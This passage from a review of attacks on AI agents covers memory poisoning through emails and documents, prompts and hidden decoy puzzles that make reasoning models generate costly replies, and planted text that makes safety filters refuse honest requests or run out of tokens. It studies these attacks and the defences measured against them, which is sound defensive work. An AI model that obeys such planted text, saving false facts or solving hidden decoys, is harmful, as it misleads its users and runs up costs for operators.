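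HERMES saved the attacker's text in 66.67% of cases, and a saved entry changed its later behaviour 64.70% of the time. OpenClaw's rates were 34.25% and 17.40%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. The save rates differed most for false facts that came with no request to remember them, of which HERMES saved 64.5% and OpenClaw 8.3%.

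Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' memory settings. This is plausible, but they tested both agents with default settings and did not change one setting at a time, so other differences between the agents may have contributed.

Torres and colleagues tested five agents as office assistants that, like Dana's, read email and calendar invitations. In one of their 16 scenarios, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. The agents saved the false information about 98% of the time, and the attack changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. The 60% rate is higher than most of the rates Yang and colleagues measured, partly because Torres and colleagues chose a later request to match each planted memory, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every later task.

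Of the five agents, ExpeL was the least likely to act on planted memories, doing so 28% to 63% of the time depending on the model. It stores records of past tasks and treats them as examples rather than facts. But it was the most vulnerable to an ordinary prompt injection, which it followed 92% of the time.

### Telling the model what not to save

The simplest defence is an instruction in the system prompt not to save anything just because a document asks for it. In *Hidden in Memory*, this cut the share of false preferences that Gemini 3.1 Pro saved from 88.6% to zero, but GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8%. An automatically improved version of the instruction lowered the share to 6.2% or less on every model. When the attackers repeated their search against the improved instruction, the share rose to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6 and 25.2% on DeepSeek V4-Pro, but stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini.

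Combining the simpler instruction with a strict form of spotlighting gave a different ranking. Under the adaptive attack, Kimi's rate was 3.0%, but DeepSeek's was 56.4%. Developers therefore need to test a defence on the model they intend to use, and retest it when they change models.

Neither instruction stopped the models from saving what a user directly asked them to remember. This is a narrow test of usefulness, because assistants also save details without being asked.

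Detectors built for prompt injection miss many memory-poisoning attacks. Dash and colleagues found that PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to look for injected text, caught 84% of attacks containing an explicit instruction or trigger, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its overall detection rate only from 38% to 48%, and raised the share of harmless texts it flagged from 0.3% to 5.3%. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap for PromptArmor, which caught 85% of their attack emails that gave orders but 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts.

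### Recording sources and restricting writes

An application can identify whether a piece of text came from the user, a colleague or a stranger. Dash and colleagues recommend recording the source with each memory, so that developers can restrict what untrusted sources may write and how the application uses those entries. They did not measure how well this works, but Torres and colleagues tested a similar idea in a defence called AM-Sentry.

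AM-Sentry has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model gives each proposed memory four scores from 0 to 1. The origin o is 1.0 for the user's own statements and 0.2 for email from an untrusted sender. The type t is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The other two scores are reliability r and future usefulness u. Ordinary code then calculates

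usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r,

vulnerability = t × (1 − o),

and saves the memory only if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability below 0.6.

An instruction from an untrusted sender has a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the application rejects it. A supplier's new bank account would probably count as contact details or a fact, with a vulnerability of at most 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. It would also look useful, so the application would save it. The same is true of the colleague's new email address in the researchers' scenario. This weakness may help explain why at least 70% of the attacks got into memory at this level on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

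At the strictest level, one model answers seven questions about each proposed memory, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then checks for signs that the memory has manipulated the first. This level let in an average of 15% of attacks with three of the models but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that struggled with the detailed format.

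AM-Sentry can also screen memories after retrieval. A model compares each memory with the current request and discards irrelevant entries, unverifiable claims from untrusted sources, and instructions that did not come from a trusted source. When this screen was combined with the strictest level, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish, or 20% with Llama.

AM-Sentry made the agent A-MEM only slightly less useful when Torres and colleagues tested them together on a simulated working week. The agent's answers were scored from 0 to 1 for how closely they matched the correct ones, and this score fell by at most about 0.04. The agent chose the right tool about as often as before. But Torres and colleagues wrote the test themselves, chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and did not try attackers who knew about the defence. AM-Sentry also relies on a language model to score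 the origin, although the application's code could record it exactly, as CaMeL does.

### Attacks that look harmless when saved

Defences that check memories at write time must do so before anyone knows how the agent will use them. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) used *MemPoison*, a benchmark that shares its name with the attack described earlier, to test how much this weakens the defence. They ran 1,227 cases on ten models and sorted the attacks into three types.

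A direct attack plants one openly false entry, such as Dana's bank account. A split attack spreads the falsehood over several entries. One might mention that the supplier has two accounts, another that the newer one is faster, and a third its number. Each entry looks harmless alone, but they cause harm when the application retrieves them together. A dormant attack plants an entry, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the month-end report, that has no effect until a particular situation arises.

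The table gives the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The last column is the share of correct answers when there was no attack.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Giving less weight to unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
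| Language model as judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Source weighting, consistency check and a filter for unusual entries | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check reduced successful direct attacks by about 90%, but split attacks by only 56% and dormant attacks by only 64%. Weighting entries by source hardly changed the results for direct attacks but reduced successful split attacks by two-thirds, probably because a split attack fails if any of its pieces is not retrieved. Combining the defences worked best against all three types of attack.

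Most of these defences reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point. That figure comes from runs without a hostile memory, so it is weak evidence of how often a filter would reject a supplier's genuine change of bank account. Some filters clearly reduced accuracy. One that rejected statistically unusual text lowered correct answers to 61.3% and still let 58.6% of all attacks succeed, compared with 62.6% of attacks without any defence.

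A scanner can also check the document before the assistant reads it. In *Hidden in Memory*, a scanner using the model Gemma-4-26B located the hostile passages with a score above 0.96, where 1 is perfect. *Hidden in Memory* also detected poisoned documents from a model's internal calculations, using a simple classifier trained on only 125 documents. This method requires access to those calculations, which most companies that rent a model over the internet don't have.

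### Approval, expiry and rollback

A user's "yes" in the chat is not enough to authorise saving a note to memory. Dash and colleagues tested hostile text that made saving conditional on a common reply from the user, such as agreeing to continue. OpenClaw saved the attacker's text in 68% of these cases and HERMES in 76%. Instead, the application's own code would have to show the user the exact note and wait for approval before saving it.

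As with the planted address in the meeting notes, Dana could judge a supplier's new bank account only if the question also showed where the account came from. She would probably approve each part of an attack split into several parts, because no part looks wrong on its own.

Deleting memories after a fixed time limits how long an attack can last. In Yang and colleagues' longest runs, planted text affected fewer tasks as time passed in four of the memory systems. With Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, so expiry would help most there. But expiry would also delete useful notes, which are often old, such as the one telling Dana's assistant that she deals with the Rotterdam warehouse. A 30-day limit would still leave the false bank account in place for a payment three weeks later. An agent could also extend the attack by saving a fresh copy of a planted memory,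 which might restart the time limit. Gao and colleagues leave expiry and access control for future work.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the memory, which in Yang and colleagues' notation is the version from before session t₀. This removes the planted entry and every copy of it, but also everything legitimate that the application has saved since. Deleting only the original entry preserves the rest but can leave copies behind, which is a serious problem in a system like A-MEM. If the application records the sources of each entry, it can find and remove the copies as well. All of these repairs depend on someone noticing the attack, and they cannot recover a payment that Dana has already sent to the wrong account.

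## ThinkTrap: short prompts that exhaust a model service

Model denial-of-service can be simpler than planting a false memory, which requires an attacker to get hostile text into somebody else's assistant. An ordinary customer can type a short question that makes the model write for many minutes. Whatever it contains, the long reply uses up processor time and keeps other people waiting.

### Why one request can be expensive

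A model reads the whole prompt in a single pass, but each token of the reply requires another full pass. Generation ends when the model produces a stop token or the reply reaches the operator's length limit.

The server stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. The cache sits in the graphics processors' memory, which is fast but scarce. It grows with every token, and the server normally frees it only when the reply is finished.

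Replies have also become longer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and on a hard problem these steps can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Services usually charge for them as output, even if the user never sees them. The price of a request is

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price).

Suppose a service charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A 100-token prompt that draws a 32,000-token reply costs

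100 × $4/1,000,000 + 32,000 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.0004 + $0.64 ≈ $0.64.

The same prompt with a 500-token reply costs about $0.01. The prompt accounts for almost none of the cost in either case, so a limit on prompt length would not prevent the expensive request.

An attacker who pays by the token pays the $0.64 himself, so the attack is unattractive unless he wants to slow the service down. He has more to gain when somebody else pays. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee can raise the provider's costs by requesting long replies, and a visitor to a shop's website can run up the shop's bill through its chatbot. An attacker can also plant text in a document or web page so that other people's applications generate the long replies.

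### What a few long replies do to a server

A small company might run its own model on a server that handles eight requests at once and generates 40 tokens per second for each. A 500-token reply then occupies one of the eight slots for 12.5 seconds, so the server can answer about 38 such requests a minute. A 32,000-token reply occupies a slot for 800 seconds, or more than 13 minutes. Eight of these long replies at once fill the server for that whole time, in which it could have generated 512 of the 500-token replies.

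The average number of occupied slots is

N = λT,

where λ is the rate at which requests arrive and T is how long each one takes. To keep all eight slots occupied for 800 seconds at a time, the attacker needs to send only one request every 100 seconds.

Real servers are less rigid than this. Many process requests in batches whose size varies, so each additional long reply slows the others before the server has to reject any requests. Memory may also run out before processing capacity does, because the cache for a long reply keeps growing.

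### From sponge examples to endless replies

Researchers were designing inputs to waste computation before chatbots became popular. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs that make a neural network use far more energy and time than usual. One way they created them was with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most successful inputs. Their work on text focused mainly on translation systems, which are built differently from today's chatbots, so some of their techniques do not work on chatbots.

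Later attacks tried to keep language models from ending their responses. In 2024 Jonas Geiping and colleagues optimised prompts to make a model repeat a greeting many times. The Engorgio attack made the stop token less likely at each step. Both methods needed access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial services do not reveal.

Also in 2024, Kuofeng Gao and colleagues described denial-of-service poisoning. The attacker tampers with the examples a developer uses to train a model further, so that the model later fails to stop generating text when it receives certain prompts. Unlike memory poisoning, this attack changes the model itself. It requires access to the training data, which an ordinary customer does not have.

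### How ThinkTrap finds its prompts

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can only send text to a service and see how long the reply is, so the attack needs neither the model's internals nor its training data. The team, from two universities in Shanghai, presented the attack in February 2026 at NDSS, an academic security conference.

ThinkTrap searches for prompts that produce long replies by representing each candidate prompt as a short list of numbers. It converts the numbers into words using the vocabulary of a freely available model, sends the words to the target and measures the length of the reply. It then generates new lists similar to those that produced the longest replies. Searching over the words themselves is difficult because there are far too many possible prompts, and changing one word can alter the reply's length unpredictably. ThinkTrap needs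 many fewer attempts because it adjusts only a few numbers at a time.

The prompts are 20 tokens long. In tests on DeepSeek R1, longer prompts gave the search more possibilities but made effective prompts harder to find within the same budget. The budget matters because the attacker pays for every reply the model generates during the search.

### What happened on commercial services

Li and colleagues tried the search on eight models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an OpenAI model listed as "GPT-o4", Mistral's Magistral, NeverSleep's Lumimaid, Meta's Llama 3.2, DeepSeek R1, a Microsoft version of R1, and a small DeepSeek model based on Qwen3. They capped replies at 4,096 tokens and counted an attack as successful when a reply reached about that length.

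The search succeeded after generating about 10,000 tokens in total on four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, but needed up to 100,000 on the others. At the prices of the time, finding a prompt cost about two cents for DeepSeek R1, ten cents for Gemini and 44 cents for the OpenAI model. ThinkTrap generally produced longer replies than four earlier methods, though sponge examples did better on Llama 3.2 when the budget was very small.

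These tests show that the search takes few resources, but they don't show the "infinite thinking" of the paper's title. Li and colleagues capped replies at 4,096 tokens, so they could not see how much longer the replies would have been without the cap. A reply of that length is not unusual for a reasoning model. When another team tested DeepSeek R1 on ordinary problems from a mathematics competition, its replies averaged about 18,000 tokens.

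A prompt found for one model often fails on another. Prompts designed for a small DeepSeek model built on Llama produced replies of fewer than 800 tokens on other models in the Llama family. They worked much better on models trained on the same set of DeepSeek R1's answers, so the weakness seems to come from that later training rather than the underlying architecture. An attacker would have to repeat the search for most new targets, but the low price of a search makes this a small obstacle.

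### The fall to 1% of normal throughput

According to the abstract of *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attack can cut a service's throughput, the number of tokens it generates per second, to as little as 1% of normal, even within the limit of ten requests a minute that many services impose. The team did not slow down a commercial service, though a reader could easily assume so because the claim directly follows a sentence about such services. The ethics statement says that all the stress tests ran on privately hosted or university-managed systems, and that commercial services received only light trial queries in June and July 2025. The slides for the conference talk likewise attribute the 1% figure to "a simulated deployment".

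It is less clear which deployment the 1% figure describes. The paper's introduction connects it to a server with 16 Huawei Ascend processors that received five hostile requests a minute. The section with the detailed results describes a different machine, with four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards running a model with 8 billion parameters, and its discussion does not mention the figure.

On the Nvidia machine, the team sent 100 prepared prompts at ten a minute and allowed replies of up to 32,768 tokens. Delays grew steadily until about the 40th prompt, when some of the earliest replies finished. This fits the formula above, since ten requests a minute that each take about four minutes keep 40 running at once. The growing caches also filled the memory. Each card used at most 4 gigabytes at the start, but the busiest used 8 after 80 prompts. Many requests then failed or timed out. The server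 partly recovered but remained very slow and was heading for another crash.

The test is good evidence that a customer who obeys the request limit can disable a small server, but much weaker evidence that the same attack would work on a large provider. The team ran the language model on consumer graphics cards with Transformers, a general-purpose software library that is not designed mainly for serving many users efficiently. A large provider can spread requests over thousands of processors, so ten long replies a minute would hardly affect its other customers. The attacker would need many accounts, each staying within the request limit.

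### ReasoningBomb: training a model to write the puzzles

ThinkTrap's search slows down as its prompts improve, because the attacker has to wait for each reply to judge a prompt, and better prompts take longer to answer. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by training a small program to predict the reply's length from the internal state of an open model that has read the prompt but not yet answered. A prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds, whereas full replies took between 23 and 191 seconds in the paper's comparison.

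They then trained a second model to write prompts that score well on this estimate. The model received no reward for prompts over the length limit, and another training term kept its text close to ordinary language. It produces short logic puzzles that a person might plausibly ask. The estimates are rough, with a correlation to the true length of 0.75 on the examples used for training and 0.56 on a different model. That was accurate enough for training, which mainly depends on identifying the better of two prompts.

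Liu and colleagues tested the puzzles on seven open models and three commercial ones. The table gives the average number of tokens the models generated.

| Prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 401 | 1,232 | 781 | 1,158 |
| Competition mathematics | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 | 11,926 |
| ReasoningBomb, up to 128 tokens | 19,015 | 9,746 | 20,930 | 17,096 |
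| ReasoningBomb, up to 256 tokens | 24,701 | 6,783 | 21,646 | 18,759 |
| ReasoningBomb, up to 512 tokens | 28,137 | 6,452 | 21,102 | 17,570 |

The commercial results are stronger evidence than ThinkTrap's, because the replies were far longer than 4,096 tokens. But the second row shows that getting a long reply doesn't require a trained attacker. Competition problems drew about 12,000 tokens on average, and puzzles from models without the special training drew between 12,000 and 14,000. ReasoningBomb's best setting drew replies at least 35% longer than these. On Claude and GPT-5, two older attacks drew longer replies than ReasoningBomb, but their prompts were thousands of tokens long.

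The puzzles' main advantage for an attacker may be that they look normal. On one open model, Qwen3-32B, Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural text with a language model that judged whether a prompt was meant to cause excessive reasoning, and the two together flagged only 0.2% of the puzzles. A provider would struggle to block these prompts without also blocking hard puzzles from legitimate users.

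To estimate the effect on other users, the team simulated a server with eight Nvidia A100 processors that handled one request at a time. When 10% of the requests were hostile and replies could reach about 32,000 tokens, the number of ordinary requests answered per minute fell from 8.52 to 4.28. The hostile requests took up 64.3% of the processing time. If a share f of requests is hostile and each takes r times as long as an ordinary one, their share of the time is

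fr / (fr + 1 − f).

With f = 0.1 and r = 16, this is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.9) = 64%, which matches the simulation. The result depends heavily on r, which was large because Liu and colleagues used short factual questions as the ordinary traffic. If the other customers were writing software or solving mathematical problems, their replies would be longer and the attacker's share would be smaller.

### Chatter Attack: making the model doubt itself

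ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb produce complete prompts, whereas *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a short prefix to an ordinary question. It optimises the prefix to make the reply begin with a phrase of doubt or reconsideration, after which the model tends to keep rechecking its own steps. Targeting a few opening words is easier than trying to control thousands of later tokens, any one of which could redirect the reply.

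One version of the attack uses the model's internal calculations. A second is meant for models that the attacker can only query, but the scores that guide it still depend on the probabilities of particular tokens, which popular services typically withhold, according to Li and colleagues. The prefixes are also easier to spot than ReasoningBomb's puzzles, because the example Miao and colleagues print is a jumble of unrelated words.

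In the headline result, a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers hosted themselves answered primary-school arithmetic questions at 31.5 times its normal length, with the average reply growing from 424 tokens to 13,346. On harder mathematics, its replies grew about 7.5 times, and its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. A larger open model, QwQ-32b, wrote only 3.3 times as much on the arithmetic questions.

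The effect was smaller on most commercial services. Prefixes designed for open models roughly doubled the length of replies from OpenAI's o3, reaching 2.7 times on one set of questions, but lengthened DeepSeek R1's arithmetic answers by only a quarter. The team also ran the query-only version against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger and more recent model. Replies to the arithmetic questions grew twelvefold, from 240 tokens to 2,860. Replies on three harder sets of tasks grew only 2.6 to 3.2 times, but they averaged up to 15,316 tokens and so took much more computation to generate.

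Miao and colleagues also measured the effect on their own server, which had one Nvidia A800 processor. It received 20 requests a minute, two of them hostile. Users waited two to three times as long for the first token, and generation slowed from about 80 tokens a second to less than 60. The effect was far milder than ThinkTrap's collapse, but the server received a fifth as many hostile requests a minute as ThinkTrap's Nvidia machine, and it ran vLLM, software designed for serving many users.

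| Attack | On commercial services | On the researchers' own servers |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkTrap | Replies of about 4,096 tokens, the team's cap | Throughput down to about 1%; memory exhausted |
| ReasoningBomb | Average replies of about 6,500 to 28,000 tokens | Ordinary requests per minute halved in a simulation |
| Chatter Attack | Replies up to about 12 times as long | Replies up to 31.5 times as long; generation about a quarter slower |

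None of the three teams tried to slow a commercial service for its other customers, which would have harmed real users. The evidence that such a service would slow down is therefore indirect. It consists of long replies from the services and slowdowns on much smaller machines.

### Three ways to measure an excessive reply

Liu and colleagues rate an attack by its amplification ratio, the number of tokens generated divided by the number in the prompt. The term comes from network attacks in which a small message triggers a large one. ReasoningBomb's ratio was 286.7 with the 128-token limit, where prompts averaged 60 tokens, and 103.7 with the 256-token limit. The paper's abstract pairs the ratio of 286.7 with the average of 18,759 tokens, although the two figures come from different settings.

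Liu and colleagues argue that the best attack uses the shortest prompt that still draws a nearly maximal reply. But at the prices in the earlier example, an average request costs about 34 cents with the 128-token limit and 38 cents with the 256-token limit, so the 256-token limit does slightly more damage despite its much lower ratio of reply length to prompt length. A high ratio matters in a network attack because the attacker has limited bandwidth. An attacker who subscribes to a model service is more likely to run out of requests, so the length of each reply matters more.

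Miao and colleagues compare the reply with the model's normal reply to the same question. This shows how much the attack changed the model's behaviour, but it favours easy questions because their normal replies are short.

Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, propose a third measure, the over-generation factor. It is

OGF = L / K,

where L is the number of tokens generated and K is the size of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The factor exceeds 1 if the model keeps generating after it has filled the window.

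They used it to compare two automated attacks on their own copy of Microsoft's small model Phi-3. An evolutionary search for prefixes of three to seven English-looking words reached an average factor of 1.39, and 25.2% of its attempts reached at least 2. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning averaged 2.70 and reached at least 2 in 64.3% of attempts. In 46% of the trained attacker's attempts, Phi-3 was still generating text when it hit the limit. Results varied widely between attempts, with a standard deviation above 1 for both attacks.

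The factor is useful for comparing attacks on one model, but it is misleading when comparing models with different context windows. A 32,000-token reply has a factor of 7.8 on a model with a 4,096-token window and 0.032 on one with a million-token window. At the same prices, both replies cost $0.64. A more useful figure for an operator is the cost per reply multiplied by the number of requests an account can make. At ten such requests a minute, one account would generate $9,216 worth of text in a day.

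## Decoy tasks, false refusals and spending limits

A provider can suspend an account that draws enormous replies, but that doesn't help if the expensive requests come from honest customers. An attacker can hide a hard problem in a web page, and a reasoning model that reads the page for a customer may solve it. Whoever runs the application pays for the extra reasoning, even though the attacker sent it nothing. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) built such an attack in *OverThink*. In ThinkTrap and *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker submits the prompts directly. Problems with scrambled premises in *Inducing Overthink* drew replies up to 26.1 times as long.

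### A hard problem inside a web page

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to check a supplier's website for holiday delivery dates. The page lists the dates, but it also contains a long, unrelated calculation. The model works through the calculation in its hidden reasoning and then correctly tells Dana that deliveries stop on 23 December. She sees a normal answer, but the company that runs the assistant pays for thousands of extra tokens.

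People are poor at predicting which problems will make a model reason longest. Three models used an average of about 21,000 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, but about 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest on problems with many small steps they can check, because a failed check makes them try again. For most tests, the researchers used Markov decision processes, in which the solver calculates the expected reward from each state of a system that moves between states at random.

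They refined these decoys by having a language model write new variants of the best ones so far. Since the same decoy can draw replies of very different lengths, they ran each one several times and scored it by

Q(d) = E[log R(d)],

the average logarithm of R(d), the number of reasoning tokens that decoy d drew. The logarithm keeps one very long reply from deciding the ranking. Decoys refined on OpenAI's o1 multiplied DeepSeek R1's reasoning by 12, slightly more than decoys refined on R1 itself, so an attacker can prepare the text without querying the target.

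The attacker also has to give the model a reason to solve the decoy. Models tended to skip it when the text told them to solve it silently but gave no reason, and some treated the request as suspicious. The versions that worked made a trivial detail of the answer depend on the decoy's result.

The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens for seven of the nine models that the team attacked with a general-purpose decoy, which fits any page. The long pages are Wikipedia articles, and the short passages average about 120 tokens.

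| Model | Long pages: normal / attacked | Short passages: normal / attacked | Correct answers on long pages: normal / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 / 7,150 (13×) | 160 / 7,440 (46×) | 91% / 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 / 5,820 (13×) | 160 / 6,120 (39×) | 76% / 72% |
| GPT-5 | 560 / 3,610 (6×) | 150 / 2,940 (20×) | 84% / 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 550 / 3,190 (6×) | 220 / 4,450 (20×) | 89% / 87% |
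| o3-mini | 560 / 2,180 (4×) | 140 / 4,900 (35×) | 88% / 84% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 / 1,710 (5×) | 140 / 2,870 (20×) | 78% / 83% |
| Mistral's reasoning model | 1,050 / 3,600 (3×) | 260 / 3,490 (13×) | 60% / 60% |

The paper's abstract quotes a 46-fold increase, which is o1's result on short passages. Under attack, o1 wrote about as much on short passages as on long pages, but without the attack the short passages needed far less reasoning. The number of extra tokens matters more to the application's owner than the ratio. At the earlier price of $20 per million output tokens, the attack adds 13 to 15 cents to the cost of each question. If a poisoned page came up in 10,000 questions a day, the attack would cost the owner about $1,300 to $1,500 daily.

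### Why the user notices little

On long pages, o1's visible answers averaged about 70 tokens with or without the attack, and they contained no trace of the decoy. Providers commonly hide the reasoning, and a user on a free or flat-rate plan never sees the cost, but she may notice the delay. Kumar and colleagues did not measure the delay, but at 40 tokens a second, o1's extra reasoning would take almost three minutes. That would look odd after a simple question, though Dana could easily assume the service was busy.

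Accuracy stayed about the same on simple factual questions but was less stable on tasks that required reasoning from a long story. On murder mysteries, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66% and o3-mini's from 60% to 50%, although Gemini's rose. Stronger decoys were also easier to notice. A refined decoy written to fit one page made GPT-5 use 15,500 reasoning tokens, but some of its answers mentioned the decoy.

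The attack also worked on coding agents that read poisoned project files or "skills" (instruction files for particular tasks). A poisoned skill raised OpenCode's reasoning from 722 tokens to 9,175 when it ran Kimi K2.6, and its code still passed every test. Codex and Claude Code reasoned only about three to four times as much, but they wrote roughly four times as much visible output, partly because they created extra files to solve the decoy. A programmer looking through the project folder might find these files.

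Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Their results show that the attack still works on a recent model but don't establish a general trend. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, against 1,710 for Claude 3.7. GPT-5 used more tokens than o3-mini on long pages but fewer on short passages (2,940 against 4,900).

### Planted text that makes a filter refuse honest requests

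Attackers usually try to get harmful requests past an application's safety filter, but they can also make it reject harmless ones. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tested this as an attack on availability in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*.

The attacker tampers with the user's prompt template, a stored passage that the software adds to everything the user sends. The attacker could do this by exploiting a flaw in the software or offering a ready-made template for download. To find the text to plant, the researchers started with an openly harmful request that the filter rejected. They then repeatedly replaced and deleted words, keeping versions that the filter still rejected but that were shorter and less obviously harmful. This produced a nearly meaningless text of about 30 characters.

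With this text in the template, Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 rejected more than 97% of legitimate requests, including programming and mathematics questions. That version of the attack required access to the filter's internal calculations. An attacker who could see only the replies blocked about 85% of requests on Llama Guard 3, but no more than 15.5% on GPT-4o. Text designed for Llama Guard 3 blocked 0.7% of requests on GPT-4o. Meta's later filters were easier to trigger than its first. Across the seven settings tested with full access, the attack blocked an average of 76% of requests on the original Llama Guard and 93% on Llama Guard 3.

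The victim sees an ordinary refusal and may blame the provider's rules. The effect resembles that of the false maintenance notice in ChatGPT's memory, but this attacker must be able to change files on the user's computer, and someone with that much access can often do worse. The user can end the attack by restoring the template.

Two existing defences reduced the attack's success but made the filter much less accurate. One made random changes to incoming text, and the other added a passage optimised to counteract hostile text. With either defence, the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejected more than 10% of harmless ones when nobody was attacking. These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and nobody seems to have published a retest on current filters.

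### Trapping a filter that reasons

Many newer agents use a language model as the filter. It reads the agent's whole context before each action, writes an analysis and then allows or blocks the action. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked this kind of filter in *From Shield to Target* with text in a web page or file that the agent fetches, so the attacker doesn't need access to the user's template.

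Puzzles like OverThink's work badly against a filter, because it treats them as material to inspect. Six earlier attacks lengthened the filter's output by at most 20%. Zhou and colleagues instead wrote text that looks like an extension of the filter's checklist, with more risks to list and more evidence to weigh. The filter carries out the extra analysis as if it were part of the original task. They developed the text on one small open model and tested it on filters built on eight others, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. It made those filters generate 13 to 63 times as many tokens.

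In trials with complete agents, the longest delays ranged from 18 times normal for an agent operating a desktop to 148 times for a group of cooperating agents. When several agents shared one filter, a single poisoned document could delay the other agents waiting to use it.

A token limit on the filter doesn't solve the problem. If the filter runs out of tokens before it finishes checking an action, the application can either allow the action, which lets the attacker bypass the filter, or block it, which stops an honest user's work. In the second case, the attacker gets much the same result as in Zhang, Xiong and Mao's attack, but does so by planting text where an agent will read it.

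### Denial of wallet

Researchers first used the term "denial of wallet" for cloud services that charge customers for each use. An attacker who triggers enough use can leave the customer with a ruinous bill while the service keeps running. Model services charge by the token, so OverThink can do the same to anyone whose application uses one.

Agents can also pay for the same text many times. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied an attacker who controls a tool that the victim's agent already uses. The tool returns a long but plausible result and suggests another call. Most agents keep earlier results in the prompt, so the provider charges for each result again at every later step. If the initial prompt has P tokens, each tool result has T, and the agent calls the model N times, the total input is

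N × P + [N(N − 1)/2] × T.

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, a 20-call session processes 230,000 input tokens, which cost $0.92 at the earlier price of $4 per million. A 40-call session processes 860,000 and costs $3.44, almost four times as much.

The team attacked models from six families and calculated prices for 69 of the attack sessions. These averaged $0.82 and reached $3.40, while the most expensive of nine honest sessions cost $0.025. These figures use list prices and ignore any discounts for repeated input, so the actual bills could be smaller. The paper reports that one session's total input was 14,293 times its first input, but the ratio is high partly because the sessions began with requests of two to ten tokens.

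An attack that grows slowly can cost the operator more than one that starts with huge results. On Llama 3.3 70B, sessions under the most direct attack ended within two turns. A version that started with small results kept the agent running longer, and the agent processed about 17 times as much input relative to the first call.

### Bills from accidents

The best-documented overruns came from software faults. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases that users of 21 agent projects reported on GitHub between 2023 and 2026. The largest loss, about $2,150, makes up most of the recorded total. Common causes include agents that repeat a failed call indefinitely and agents that hand work to many other agents without a shared budget.

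None of Khan's eight categories covers deliberate attacks. He searched public bug reports for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", so he would probably have missed an attack that a company discovered from its invoice and investigated privately. His figures show that an agent can run up a large bill before anyone notices, but they don't measure how often attackers cause this.

Hostile messages can cost money even when they fail. Irarrázaval's public experiment cost him roughly eight cents per email, although he had invited the emails and the senders were trying to get his secret, not run up his bill. Thieves can also run up a bill without planting any text, by using stolen keys. Bitsight found a hacking tool that does this.

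### Which limits stop which attacks

Every limit on computation also limits some legitimate work.

| Defence | Attack it limits | Honest task it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the length of each reply | ThinkTrap and OverThink, down to the cap | A long proof or a large program |
| Limit on tokens per minute | An account that sends a few very expensive requests | A batch of month-end reports |
| Budget per user or task | Large bills from any cause | An audit that turns out bigger than expected |
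| Limit on an agent's steps | Tools and pages that keep requesting another call | Research across many sources |
| Fair scheduling | One account that slows everybody else down | A long reply at a busy time |
| Screening for decoys | OverThink | Questions about a document that contains real exercises |
| Shortening old tool results | Repeated charges for long results | A comparison of the exact wording of contracts |

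A cap on reply length is the simplest of these. Cutting the maximum from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 reduces the maximum price of a reply from 64 cents to eight. But if the cap includes reasoning, reasoning about a decoy task can use up the whole allowance before the model starts its answer. Kumar and colleagues warn that the customer may then pay for an incomplete or empty reply. Khan says that some providers' output caps don't cover hidden reasoning, so developers should check what a cap covers before relying on it.

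Kumar and colleagues suggest deciding how much reasoning to allow from the user's question alone, because the attacker cannot change that question. This would work well for Dana's question about deliveries. It would work less well if she asked "Is this contract consistent?", because the difficulty of that question depends on the attached document. Choosing a lower reasoning setting also helps somewhat. Under attack, o1 used 4,940 reasoning tokens at its low setting and 10,180 at its high one.

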